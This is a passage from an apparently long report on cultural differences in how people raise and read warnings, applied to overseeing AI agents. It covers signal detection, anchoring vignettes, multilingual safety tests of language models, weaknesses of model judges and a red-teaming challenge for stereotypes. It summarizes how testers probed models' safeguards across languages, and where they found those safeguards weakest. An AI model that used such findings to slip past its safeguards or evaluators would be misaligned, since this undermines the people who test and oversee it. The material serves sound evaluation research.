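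Stopping a line is a fairly simple decision because the line can restart and nobody has to agree on a lasting remedy first, whereas a ringi proposal may concern an investment that is hard to reverse. Managers can also act quickly in an emergency. One Japanese president told Yamazaki that when his plant shipped car seats for the wrong side to a customer in Indonesia, two managers came straight to him for an urgent decision. Stopping is not always the safe choice, since postponing a release that closes a security hole could do more harm than going ahead.

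### The same cord in two American factories

Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) takes these figures from a BBC article and attributes the gap to trust at Toyota and fear at Ford. Both plants are in the United States, so a difference in national power distance can't explain the gap.

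The figures are rough. Gemba Academy, a training company, reports 5,000 pulls a day at the Kentucky plant, based on a virtual tour. That is more than ten times the BBC's figure. Neither source adjusts for the number of workers, and a new plant may differ from an established one in many ways. Still, a gap this large would be hard to explain by size alone.

Both plants had a cord, so having a formal procedure didn't ensure that workers would use it. A likely reason for the gap is what happened after a pull, since workers will probably pull the cord again if they get help but not if they get a reprimand. Overseers may likewise avoid using an AI agent's stop button if the first of them to press it has to explain the lost sales to her boss.

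### Preferences in 12 countries

If consensus procedures simply reflected what people prefer, people in countries known for them should prefer to decide with others. Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) tested this with 3,517 adults in 12 countries in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*. Participants read up to six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to buy an orchard or a herd of animals, and chose among four ways of deciding. The table shows the range across the 12 samples in the first stage.

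| Basis for the decision | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | 37%, Tamil and Meitei speakers in India | 60%, South Africa |
| Gut feeling | 23%, China | 40%, Canada |
| Friends' advice | 9%, South Africa | 22%, Tamil and Meitei speakers in India |
| Strangers' most common advice | 2%, Slovakia | 12%, Germany |

Most people in every sample preferred to rely on themselves, from 69 per cent in China to 87 per cent in Slovakia. So did an estimated 72 per cent in two Indigenous communities in Peru and Ecuador. People in samples that put more emphasis on relationships chose advice more often. Differences between samples accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in preferences, compared with 20 per cent for differences between individuals. Edouard Machery, one of the researchers, told Pittwire (2025), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that the teams found this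 lack of cultural variation the most surprising result.

The options may have made advice look unattractive, because in the first stage choosing it meant following it even against one's own reasoning. When the researchers dropped that condition in a later stage, the self-reliant share was still 72 per cent. But no option let the people affected work out a decision together, which is the point of nemawashi. The study also measured what people said they would do in private life, not how they approve things at work.

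Participants expected other people in their culture to rely on friends' advice roughly as often as on their own judgment. They may have overstated their own independence or misjudged everyone else. If they misjudged others, a consultation rule could survive because everyone thinks their colleagues want it. Either way, a manager who would rather decide alone may still circulate a proposal because the firm requires it, so an agent can't infer from her nationality which procedure she has to follow.

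### Advice taking in China and Germany

Preferring to decide alone doesn't mean ignoring advice when it arrives. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, measured what people do with it. They asked 142 Chinese and 149 German students to estimate rainfall in 12 unnamed regions, each time from three or six imperfect measurements. The students then saw an adviser's estimate, based on three or six other measurements, and could revise their own. The weight of advice is how far they moved towards it:

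weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The Chinese students gave advice an average weight of 0.44, and the Germans gave it 0.37. For someone who first estimated 1,000 and received advice of 1,200, these weights would give final estimates of 1,088 and 1,074. The best average weight was 0.5, because students and advisers had equally good information overall, so both groups gave advice too little weight. The Chinese students most often averaged the two estimates, while the Germans most often ignored the advice.

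Schultze and Chen designed the task to avoid a problem in an earlier comparison of French and Japanese students. That study's questions, such as when Marilyn Monroe died, were probably harder for the Japanese students, and people take more advice on hard questions.

The new result could reflect a Chinese norm of compromise, but Schultze and Chen also consider lower uncertainty avoidance in China and a stronger wish to make an effort for the experimenter. The German students were about five years older on average, and the researchers didn't preregister the study. The gap of 7 percentage points is also small compared with the variation between studies within one country. Average weights range from under 20 to almost 80 per cent in published German studies, and from 24 to 65 per cent in Chinese ones.

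Neither group responded enough to the quality of the advice. When the adviser had six measurements instead of three, the Chinese students gave the advice about 5 percentage points more weight and the Germans about 9. Weighting every measurement equally would have required a rise of about 17 points. An overseer who makes the same mistake would treat an agent's report based on 200 test runs much like one based on 100. A supervisor who has to answer yes or no also can't choose a point between their own judgment and the advice, as many of the students did, unless the shop can release the update to some of its customers first.

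## Detecting mismatches

Suppose the supervisor of the payments agent reads its warning and releases the update anyway. She may have mistaken a hint for an idle remark, which would be a mismatch. But she may also have read a poor translation, been unaware of what a refund fault can do, or decided that a day's delay was worse than the risk. A log that contains only the warning and the release fits all four explanations. To tell them apart, a tester has to change one thing at a time and see whether the decision changes.

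| Explanation | What the tester changes or asks | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | States the same warning outright | She stops the release |
| Lack of skill | Explains what the fault would do | She stops the release, though a blunt warning alone made no difference |
| Poor translation | Supplies a corrected translation that is just as indirect as the original | She stops the release |
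| Different values | Asks her to restate the warning and its consequences | She restates them correctly and still releases the update |

A single decision proves little, because the person might have decided differently on another day. The methods below apply the same reasoning to many cases.

### Planted faults

An organisation rarely knows how many real faults its staff missed, but it can plant known faults and count how many they miss. For example, two teams could each review 100 cases with a known fault and 100 without one.

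| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases reported | 69% | 50% |
| Sound cases reported (false alarms) | 31% | 16% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reporting threshold, *c* | 0 | 0.5 |

A manager who counted only the reported faults would conclude that Team B is worse at finding them. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), separates the ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones from the willingness to report. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of some strength, that faulty cases give stronger impressions on average, and that the reviewer speaks up when the impression exceeds a threshold. If *H* is the share of faults reported and *F* the share of false alarms, then:

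*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0, 69 per cent about 0.5, 31 per cent about −0.5 and 16 per cent about −1. Team A's sensitivity is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 and Team B's is 0 − (−1) = 1. The teams are equally good at telling faulty cases from sound ones, but Team B needs stronger evidence before it reports a fault. If Team B had reported 50 per cent of the faults with 31 per cent false alarms, its sensitivity would be 0.5, and the manager would be right to worry about the team's skill.

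A high threshold can make sense when false alarms are expensive. If one case in ten is faulty, Team A's threshold minimizes average cost when a missed fault costs nine times as much as a false alarm. For Team B's threshold, the ratio is about 5.5. In the refund example, a missed fault costs about 50 times as much as a needless delay, so both teams should report on much weaker evidence.

The test needs a fair number of cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases per team, the difference between the thresholds is about 3.7 times its standard error. With 20 of each, the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, and reviewers who suspect a test may report more than they normally would.

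### Private reports, public reports and their readers

The threshold doesn't show why Team B holds back. Its members may fear embarrassing a colleague, or they may want more proof. The tester can randomly assign some cases to a form that no manager sees and the rest to an open meeting. If Team B reports 69 per cent of faults with 31 per cent false alarms on the form, but 50 per cent of faults with 16 per cent false alarms in the meeting, having an audience raises its threshold. Face and deference are then plausible causes. If the figures are 50 and 16 per cent in both conditions, the team's caution doesn't depend on who is listening. Each case should appear in only one condition, because people may speak more freely after committing themselves on paper.

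Neither condition tests whether anyone understands the reports. For that, the tester can give each team's correct fault reports to readers from both teams. Suppose the readers recognise the following number of warnings out of 100:

| | Readers from Team A | Readers from Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by Team A | 90 | 88 |
| Reports by Team B | 55 | 85 |

Each team understands its own reports well, and the failure occurs only when Team A reads Team B's, as we would expect from a mismatch. If both teams had recognised only 55 of Team B's warnings, the reports would be unclear to everyone. The test also needs some reports on sound cases, because otherwise a reader who treats every message as a warning would get a perfect score. A developer could run the same test on an AI agent by having it write the reports and recruiting readers from several countries.

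### Anchoring vignettes

Planting faults requires a known right answer, which ratings of a report's helpfulness don't have. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed anchoring vignettes for such ratings. People rate themselves and a few hypothetical people, described in short texts, on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in these ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. For evaluators of AI systems, fixed sample answers can replace the hypothetical people.

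Suppose three evaluators rate helpfulness from 1 to 5. Each rates a weak sample report, a strong sample report and a new report by the payments agent.

| Evaluator | Weak sample | Strong sample | New report | Position of the new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between the samples |
| Bo | 3 | 5 | 4 | Between the samples |
| Chitra | 1 | 3 | 3 | Level with the strong sample |

The raw ratings suggest that Ana and Chitra agree and that Bo likes the report more. Relative to how each of them rated the samples, however, Ana and Bo agree and Chitra likes it most. The simplest correction replaces each rating of the report with one of five positions: below the weak sample, level with it, between the two samples, level with the strong sample, or above it. This doesn't work for an evaluator who rates the weak sample above the strong one, so the choice of samples matters.

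One of the method's two assumptions is response consistency, which means that evaluators use the scale in the same way for the samples as for everything else. It fails if Chitra rates anonymous samples frankly but adds two points for the client's new model out of courtesy. Her politeness would then look like a high opinion even after the correction. Vignettes can therefore correct for a tendency to choose the midpoint or the extremes, but not for a courtesy bias that affects only the client's product.

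A developer could check whether courtesy raises evaluators' ratings by showing them the same answer twice, first as an anonymous sample and then as the work of the client's model. A higher rating for the answer attributed to the client's model would suggest courtesy, although evaluators who recognise the answer may just repeat their first rating. *The validity of anchoring vignettes*, a student thesis with 48 participants, used a similar method, giving each person a "replica" vignette describing someone with exactly that person's own health problems.

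Vignette equivalence is the assumption that everyone understands the samples the same way. It fails if the weak sample is "It might be worth looking at the refund module again before release" and one group reads this as a clear warning. That group would rate the sample higher because it understood a stronger warning, and correcting for the difference in ratings would remove the mismatch the developer was looking for. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions on World Health Organization vignettes, with 52,388 people in ten countries. The results for response consistency were encouraging, but people in different countries and socioeconomic groups seemed to read the same description as different levels of health. Samples that differ in something countable, such as whether they give the number of failed runs, are probably safer than samples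 that differ in tone.

### Measurement invariance

Surveys of overseers often combine several statements into a single score, for example for trust in an agent. Measurement invariance means that the score relates to actual trust in the same way in every group. The usual model of a person's answer to one statement is:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer rises with trust, and the intercept is the answer expected from someone with zero trust. Jan-Benedict Steenkamp and Hans Baumgartner described the standard sequence of tests in *Assessing Measurement Invariance in Cross-National Consumer Research* (1998).

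| Level | What has to be the same in each group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong together | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How trust relates to other things, such as checking |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of trust |

Suppose one statement is "I rarely criticise the agent's reports", with a loading of 0.5, and both groups have a trust level of 4. In a group where people criticise freely, the intercept is 1 and the average answer is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. In a group where people avoid criticising anyone, the intercept is 2 and the average answer is 4, so this group seems to trust the agent more, although both trust it equally. If the other statements show no such gap, the scalar test will identify this one, and the researchers can drop it or give it a separate intercept for each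 group.

The test can miss a tendency to agree with everything. If the second group has this tendency and all the loadings are equal, every answer rises by the same amount and the rise appears in the model as more trust. Adding statements worded in the opposite direction helps to expose this habit. The uniform zone effect in Saakyan and colleagues' analysis of safety raters is ambiguous in the same way. Chien and colleagues compared average trust in automation in three countries, but those averages support a ranking only if the questionnaire has scalar invariance.

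### Parallel prompts

Testers usually compare a model's behaviour across languages by writing parallel prompts, translations of the same requests. Several governments' AI safety institutes have done this together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024. Its members are nine countries and the European Union, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

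*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language checked its judgments. The speakers rated an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, and safeguards against manipulation were the weakest.

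Parallel prompts are not always equivalent. One prompt about misusing *The Waste Land* no longer described a copyright violation once the Cantonese test used a Canadian setting, because T. S. Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, though people may write to a chatbot informally. Using one standard form of each language also misses other differences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists dialect, transliteration and switching between languages among the things that can change a model's behaviour.

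A model can also answer in a different language from the prompt. When prompted in Cantonese, one model answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42 per cent of the time. In one part of the Japanese test, 62 per cent of the answers were in English. A score for "Japanese" may therefore be a poor measure of how a model words things in Japanese, unless the testers report the Japanese and English answers separately.

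Human labels can also be inconsistent. In one case, the English and French answers had similar content, but only the French annotator considered them detailed enough to enable harm. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the differences in verdict between English and other languages to real differences in content, and the rest to the evaluators. Korean reviewers disagreed with each other, and one changed their mind on a second reading. Having two or more native speakers label each answer independently would at least show how much of a gap between languages is ordinary disagreement between annotators.

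### Translating everything into English first

Translating every answer into English so that one team or one model can judge them all is cheaper, but the result then depends partly on how the translator interprets indirect sentences. If the translator changes "a little difficult" to "impossible", the English reader sees an explicit refusal where the original only implied one. If the translator keeps "a little difficult", an English reader may not see a refusal at all.

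Translation can also make a bad answer look better. In the joint test, one Telugu answer was so garbled that the translators could offer only an "estimated translation", which reads like a muddled biography of a film star. A judge who saw only the English might mark it as off topic and not know that the original was incomprehensible. Translation would also hide the mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin.

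Native speakers can avoid these problems by labelling the original text, preferably phrase by phrase, as in *Pushback in a Haystack*. To measure how much translation affects the labels, testers can have bilingual annotators label some of the original texts and other annotators label English translations of the same texts. If a refusal appears only in the first set of labels, the translation has lost it.

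### Model judges across languages

Developers often use a language model as the judge because human annotation is slow. In Vij and colleagues' test, the judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. When they disagreed, the judge had most often accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

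The Japanese team published enough detail to analyze the judge as a detector of planted faults. The table covers 400 answers from each model, with the human labels treated as correct.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers that the judge caught | 41 of 81 | 11 of 30 |
| Acceptable answers that it wrongly flagged | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
| Refusals that it recognised | 67 of 152 | 150 of 224 |

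The judge raised no false alarms but missed about half or more of the unacceptable answers, so its main problem seems to be a very high threshold for calling an answer unacceptable, not an inability to tell good answers from bad. If so, an instruction to flag borderline cases for human review might catch many of the misses. However, the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. Some may have gone along with its "unacceptable" labels, which would make the absence of false alarms weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy.

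Indirectness caused the clearest errors. English refusals typically began with "I cannot", while Farsi refusals often began with an explanation or offered only a legal alternative. The judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. A similar judge screening the payments agent's logs could easily overlook the supervisor's "That may be a little difficult".

Errors like these can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are unacceptable in English and 24 per cent in Japanese, and the judge catches 90 per cent of them in English but only half in Japanese. The automated report would put the rate of unacceptable answers at 18 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Japanese, so the model would look safer in Japanese when it is actually less safe. Similar automated scores can also be misleading. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's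 *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until human experts found errors in them.

Judging an agent's actions is harder than judging a single answer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test by the network, in which two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. One agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent, with no consistent pattern across languages. Depending on the language, one model judge disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Roughly 35 per cent of runs passed overall, so a judge that failed every run would have disagreed with the humans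 about that often. The model judges may have done no better in the languages where they disagreed with the humans most.

The judges were mostly more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter, so a developer can't apply one correction to every language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some of the agents' failures came from the test itself. When translators changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the task relied on, the tool could fail, and the agent would appear less capable in that language.

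### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Red teaming means looking for ways to make a system fail. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red teaming event, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). In the in-person part, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, looked for cultural stereotypes in four models. They had to write as ordinary users, not attackers, first in English and then in a regional language. Annotators upheld 67.2 per cent of participants' flags on regional-language responses, compared with 49.2 per cent on English ones.

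IMDA cautiously interprets this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But these percentages aren't failure rates, because they leave out every response that nobody flagged. Participants may also have found stereotypes more easily in their own language. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English responses, while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones, so part of the 18-point gap could come from annotators having different thresholds. Having all the annotators score the same sample responses, as in the vignette method, would have helped to check this.

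The cause of a model's error can be hard to identify. In one exchange, a Thai participant asked a model about the idiom "old chicken, mother snakehead fish" and supplied a false, derogatory meaning. The model repeated that meaning, although the idiom often describes someone clever or experienced. The model may have deferred to the user or not known the idiom. Asking what the idiom means, without suggesting an answer, would distinguish between these causes.

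IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. That round tested data leakage instead of stereotypes, so it can't show whether newer models have improved on stereotypes.

### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

Tests of "cultural" ability often measure different things under the same name. Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, propose three levels of ability, based on theories of how people communicate across cultures. They leave out motives and attitudes, which they don't attribute to models, and keep only behaviour that a tester can observe in text.

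| Level | What the model does | How to test it | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Gives accurate information about a culture | Factual questions | Can it explain that "a little difficult" may be a refusal? |
| Sensitivity | Describes differences without ranking cultures or stereotyping | Single prompts that experts label for tone and framing | Does it avoid claiming that all Japanese managers speak this way? |
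| Competence | Adapts when new information comes up | Conversations that introduce a cue after the first answer | Once told that the phrase means no in this office, does it stop? |

The distinction is useful because a high score on factual questions is weak evidence of performance at the other two levels. For instance, models did much better on taarof in Persian than in English, so knowledge a model has in one setting may not affect its behaviour in another. However, the proposal includes no experiment. Nobody has shown that the levels form a sequence or that evaluators can score them consistently, and Nejadgholi and colleagues accept that the boundaries overlap.

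For oversight, the larger gap is that no level specifically covers working out what someone means. An agent could explain indirect refusals, describe them respectfully and change its tone when asked, yet still pay the 340 customers. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a broader classification of language model abilities, puts indirect requests and politeness under pragmatic competence, separate from cultural competence. That fits the refund case better, because the supervisor's meaning depends on the month-end accounts as much as on her culture.

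A competence test that gives credit whenever a model changes its style after a user mentions a nationality could also reward the model for softening a warning that the user needed in plain words. Nejadgholi and colleagues point to another ability that researchers have rarely tested: noticing that a norm may be local and asking for the missing information before answering. An agent that asked its supervisor "Do you mean I shouldn't pay them today?" would have that ability, even if it knew nothing about the supervisor's country.

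## Correcting mismatches, and whether a model should adapt its style

The supervisor who released the update might have stopped it if the agent had reported how serious the fault was and what she should do about it. But a clearer report wouldn't help a tester who is afraid to file one, or a reviewer who believes the agent over his own reading of the logs. These failures need different remedies, and most of the evidence for them comes from hospitals and airlines, which used them long before people began supervising AI agents.

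### Fixed report fields

A form with separate fields for severity, confidence and requested action removes most of the guesswork from a message such as "It might be worth looking at the refund module again before release", and an empty field is easy to spot.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a similar idea on hospital handovers, in which a doctor going off shift briefs a colleague about each patient. Doctors on the children's wards of nine hospitals had to state how ill each patient was and what still needed doing, and the colleague had to summarise what they had heard. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and handovers took about as long as before. But the hospitals also trained and observed the doctors, and the study had no control group, so the handover format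 may account for only part of the improvement.

With fields, the refund message might begin, "Good morning, and thank you for looking at this before the release." The rest would be a form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Severity | High: some customers could receive refunds twice, at a cost of about €100,000 |
| Evidence | The refund test failed in 14 of 200 runs, all without the duplicate check |
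| Confidence | 90% that the fault would also occur in the live shop |
| Requested action | Stop the 9:00 release and switch the duplicate check back on |
| If nobody replies | The release waits |

The greeting can be as warm as the reader likes, because deleting it would change nothing in the form. The fields also separate two percentages that are easy to confuse. The test fails in 7 per cent of runs, but the agent is 90 per cent sure the fault is real. At that level of confidence, going ahead would lose €90,000 on average, while a day's delay would cost €2,000.

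A form leaves out anything its designer didn't anticipate. This one has no place to record who switched off the duplicate check. The omission spares the supervisor embarrassment, but it also means she may give the same instruction next week. Adding a "cause" field would fix this. The severity levels also need definitions, because someone who avoids the ends of a scale may choose "medium" where a colleague would choose "high". Tying "high" to something checkable, such as customers losing money, would reduce this difference. Testing the form on releases with deliberately planted faults would show whether it helps overseers stop more faulty releases or only makes them stop more releases overall.

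### Reading an instruction back

Pilots repeat a controller's clearance so that the controller can catch mistakes. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues measured the benefit of this practice in hospital laboratories, in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004). Staff asked the recipients of 822 telephone calls to repeat the message, and found and corrected 29 errors, or 3.5 per cent.

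Repeating the exact words works for names and numbers, but an indirect instruction needs a paraphrase. If the payments agent repeats "That may be a little difficult", the supervisor will confirm that she wrote it, and the agent still won't know what she meant. It should say what it will do: "I'll leave the 340 refunds unpaid until you tell me otherwise." This is also less awkward than asking her whether she meant no, because she can answer "yes, thank you" without refusing outright.

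Reading back every instruction could cause approval fatigue. Suppose the agent misreads two of 100 instructions a day, and a supervisor who has to confirm all 100 catches 30 per cent of the misreadings. If the agent reads back only the ten instructions that would be hard to undo, she might catch 90 per cent of the misreadings among them. Even if only one of the two misreadings is in that group, she would catch an average of 0.9 a day instead of 0.6, and the one that isn't read back to her would be easier to reverse.

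### Stepped wording for raising a concern

Airlines train crews to raise a concern in increasingly blunt steps. In the 1990s, Robert Besco, a pilot and psychologist, proposed four steps under the acronym PACE. A tester who is worried about the refund module could apply them to the head of payments as follows:

| Step | What the tester might say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "Have you seen the results of the refund test?" |
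| Alert | "If we release now, some customers could get their refunds twice." |
| Challenge | "I don't think we should release at nine. Can we wait until the test passes?" |
| Emergency | "Stop the release now." |

The steps help a listener who misses hints, because a blunter message follows. They also protect the speaker, who can be blunt because the procedure requires it. The Air Florida first officer instead softened his warning as the danger grew, going from "That's not right" to "maybe it is."

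The evidence that such training works is mixed. In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management, the wider programme of teamwork training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the studies couldn't establish whether flights became safer. In a randomised experiment by Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016), practising anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on speaking up were not significantly better at challenging colleagues in a simulated operation than those who hadn't.

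*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that American courses also worked less well in other countries, partly because the advice to question captains clashed with local norms about rank. A fixed script for questioning a captain might suit those airlines better than general encouragement to be assertive, since a junior who follows it is obeying a rule, but this needs testing.

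An AI agent could use the same steps when nobody answers. If a release is ten minutes away, the agent should start at "challenge", because a gentle question would waste time. The "Wait a minute" phrase mainly affects whether a model objects at all, so it could complement the steps.

### Private and confidential reports

A script is little help to someone who expects to be punished for speaking up. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots and controllers describe safety problems, NASA removes their names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't use the reports to penalise them. NASA can contact a reporter for details before deleting the name, which anonymous reports wouldn't allow. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is.

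A confidential channel suits recurring problems, such as a manager who always overrules the agent's warnings. It is too slow to stop a release at nine o'clock. It also may not hide who made a report in a small team, because if only one person ran the refund test, everyone will know who reported the problem.

An AI system could also deliver criticism privately so that no colleague has to. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, asked nine people to design an AI co-host that would help everyone take part in video meetings. The designers wanted it to give negative feedback privately and to ask people before stepping in. The researchers then built a simple version and ran 12 meetings with 68 participants in total, using the co-host in seven of the meetings. People preferred being asked first. But hosts and people who talked too much explained the criticism away, and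 Houtti and colleagues conclude that AI systems exert little social pressure. A private warning from an agent may spare the supervisor embarrassment but be just as easy to dismiss.

Participants nevertheless rated the meetings with the co-host more highly. That should make firms cautious about judging a remedy by how much people like it. The study was exploratory and didn't compare cultures.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

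Deference calls for a different remedy, such as having overseers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways to make people think: delaying the AI's recommendation and letting people choose whether to see it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) reports that these measures reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the measures that reduced overreliance most.

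The benefit is less clear when people write text instead of choosing an answer. Ashktorab and her colleagues at IBM gave 34 people eight tasks each, in which they wrote replies to questions about a company's staff benefits with suggestions from a language model that sometimes invented facts. The researchers tested three measures, one of which asked people to formulate their own reply before using the model's. The measures improved the text overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from the invented facts. Participants often wrote a correct reply and then added the model's suggestion, even when the two contradicted each other.

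A supervisor could write "hold the release" and then paste in the agent's statement that every test has passed. Anyone who read the log later might not know which one reflected the supervisor's decision. Requiring the supervisor to choose "release" or "hold", and to give a reason for changing the answer, would prevent this. It would also let an auditor see how often a supervisor defers to the agent by abandoning a first judgment that was right.

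This remedy works only if the overseer has evidence besides the agent's report. A supervisor who knows about the release only from that report can't form an independent opinion before reading it. She would need to read the test logs first, which takes time and some skill.

### Confidence wording for each language

A developer can ask speakers of each language what probability phrases mean to them, instead of translating a table made for English. For example, to convey 70 per cent to the median reader in the Jinan park, a model should use the Chinese phrase for "very likely".

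That solution has two weaknesses. People who speak the same language still disagree about what a phrase means, so even the best phrase will mislead some of them. And if someone translates the report back into English, a 70 per cent risk becomes "very likely", which the IPCC reserves for risks above 90 per cent. Adding a number helps with both. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested people in 24 countries and found that they came closer to the intended meaning when each phrase came with its numerical range.

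Neither the phrase nor the number will help if the model's confidence is wrong. Developers also have to check calibration in each language by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the model is right.

### The argument for adapting to the overseer

All of these remedies ask people to adjust to a common procedure. A language model could instead adjust to them, by giving blunt reports to the first supervisor and tactful ones to the second. The argument for doing so has three premises:

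1. Overseers understand messages better in a style they are used to.
2. A model can identify the style an overseer is used to.
3. Changing the style of a message doesn't change its content.

If all three are true, a model that adapts will help its overseers understand more without telling them anything different, so it should adapt.

#### Does a familiar style help?

Within a single team, people who are used to indirect criticism probably do understand it, since colleagues learn what each other's hints mean. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that this also holds for messages from an AI. If Chinese speakers are used to indirect criticism, indirect pushback should have been enough to correct their beliefs in *Pushback in a Haystack*. It was enough only when praise or confirmation came first, and that comparison was too small and uneven to base a policy on.

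Familiar wording can also weaken a warning. Rathi and colleagues' results suggest that Japanese readers discount hedges. If so, when a model hedges in Japanese because its readers expect it to, they may ignore the warning.

A defender can fairly reply that these studies compared languages and that nobody gave people reports in the style they personally were used to, but this also means the premise is untested.

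#### Can a model identify a person's style?

Language and nationality are the easiest clues to obtain, but they are poor guides to an individual's preferences. Suppose 70 per cent of the supervisors who write in some language prefer softened reports. A model that softens its reports for all of them will use the wrong style for three in ten, and will be stereotyping the rest even though the style suits them.

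Plain wording is the cautious default, even where most people prefer tact, because the two mistakes aren't equally harmful. If 100 such supervisors each receive one softened warning about a €100,000 fault, and 10 of the 30 who need plain wording miss it, the losses come to €1 million. Plain warnings would avoid these losses, provided the other 70 supervisors understand them, but would make those 70 uncomfortable. Softening would be worthwhile only if sparing each of them that discomfort were worth more than about €14,000.

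A model could instead infer an overseer's preferences from her messages, which avoids the stereotype but introduces other errors. People soften their words less when they address a subordinate, so an overseer's blunt orders to an agent don't show how she would like to receive bad news. In one study by Fischer and Orasanu, pilots hinted when they spoke to captains, but pilots in another of their studies preferred colleagues to say "we need to". And if the overseer uses an AI writing tool, as in Sakai and colleagues' email experiment, the model may be learning from another model's style.

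The simplest approach is to let overseers choose the style. With a setting for "brief and direct" or "more courteous", nobody has to guess an overseer's culture, and overseers can change the setting if it doesn't suit them. But Buçinca's participants disliked the measures that helped them most, so overseers may choose a style that leaves them less well informed. The setting should therefore control the greeting and the tone of the explanation, but not whether the report gives a severity.

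#### Does style leave the content unchanged?

Some changes of style are harmless, such as opening a report with "Good morning". But many softeners look like hedges, so a reader may take "this may have caused the fault" as a statement of doubt when it was meant politely. Moving a warning below three paragraphs of thanks doesn't change the facts, but it makes people less likely to read the warning. A model that softens its reports for people who prefer a softer style could therefore hide warnings from them.

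A developer can test whether changing a report's style changes what readers learn from it by giving two groups different versions and asking each what is wrong, how likely it is and what they should do. Keeping the severity, evidence, confidence and requested action identical in every version should prevent most differences in the answers, but not all, because a reader may take a cheerful introduction as a sign that what follows is routine.

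#### Mixed teams

Even if all three premises were true, they would concern one message and one reader, whereas several people usually read an agent's reports. Suppose the agent writes half its reports like Speaker A, whose hedges meant a 40 per cent chance of a problem, and half like Speaker B, whose hedges meant 14 per cent. An auditor who reads 100 reports of each kind, without knowing which is which, will find problems behind 15 of 78 hedges, or 19 per cent, which is too low for the reports written like Speaker A and too high for those written like Speaker B.

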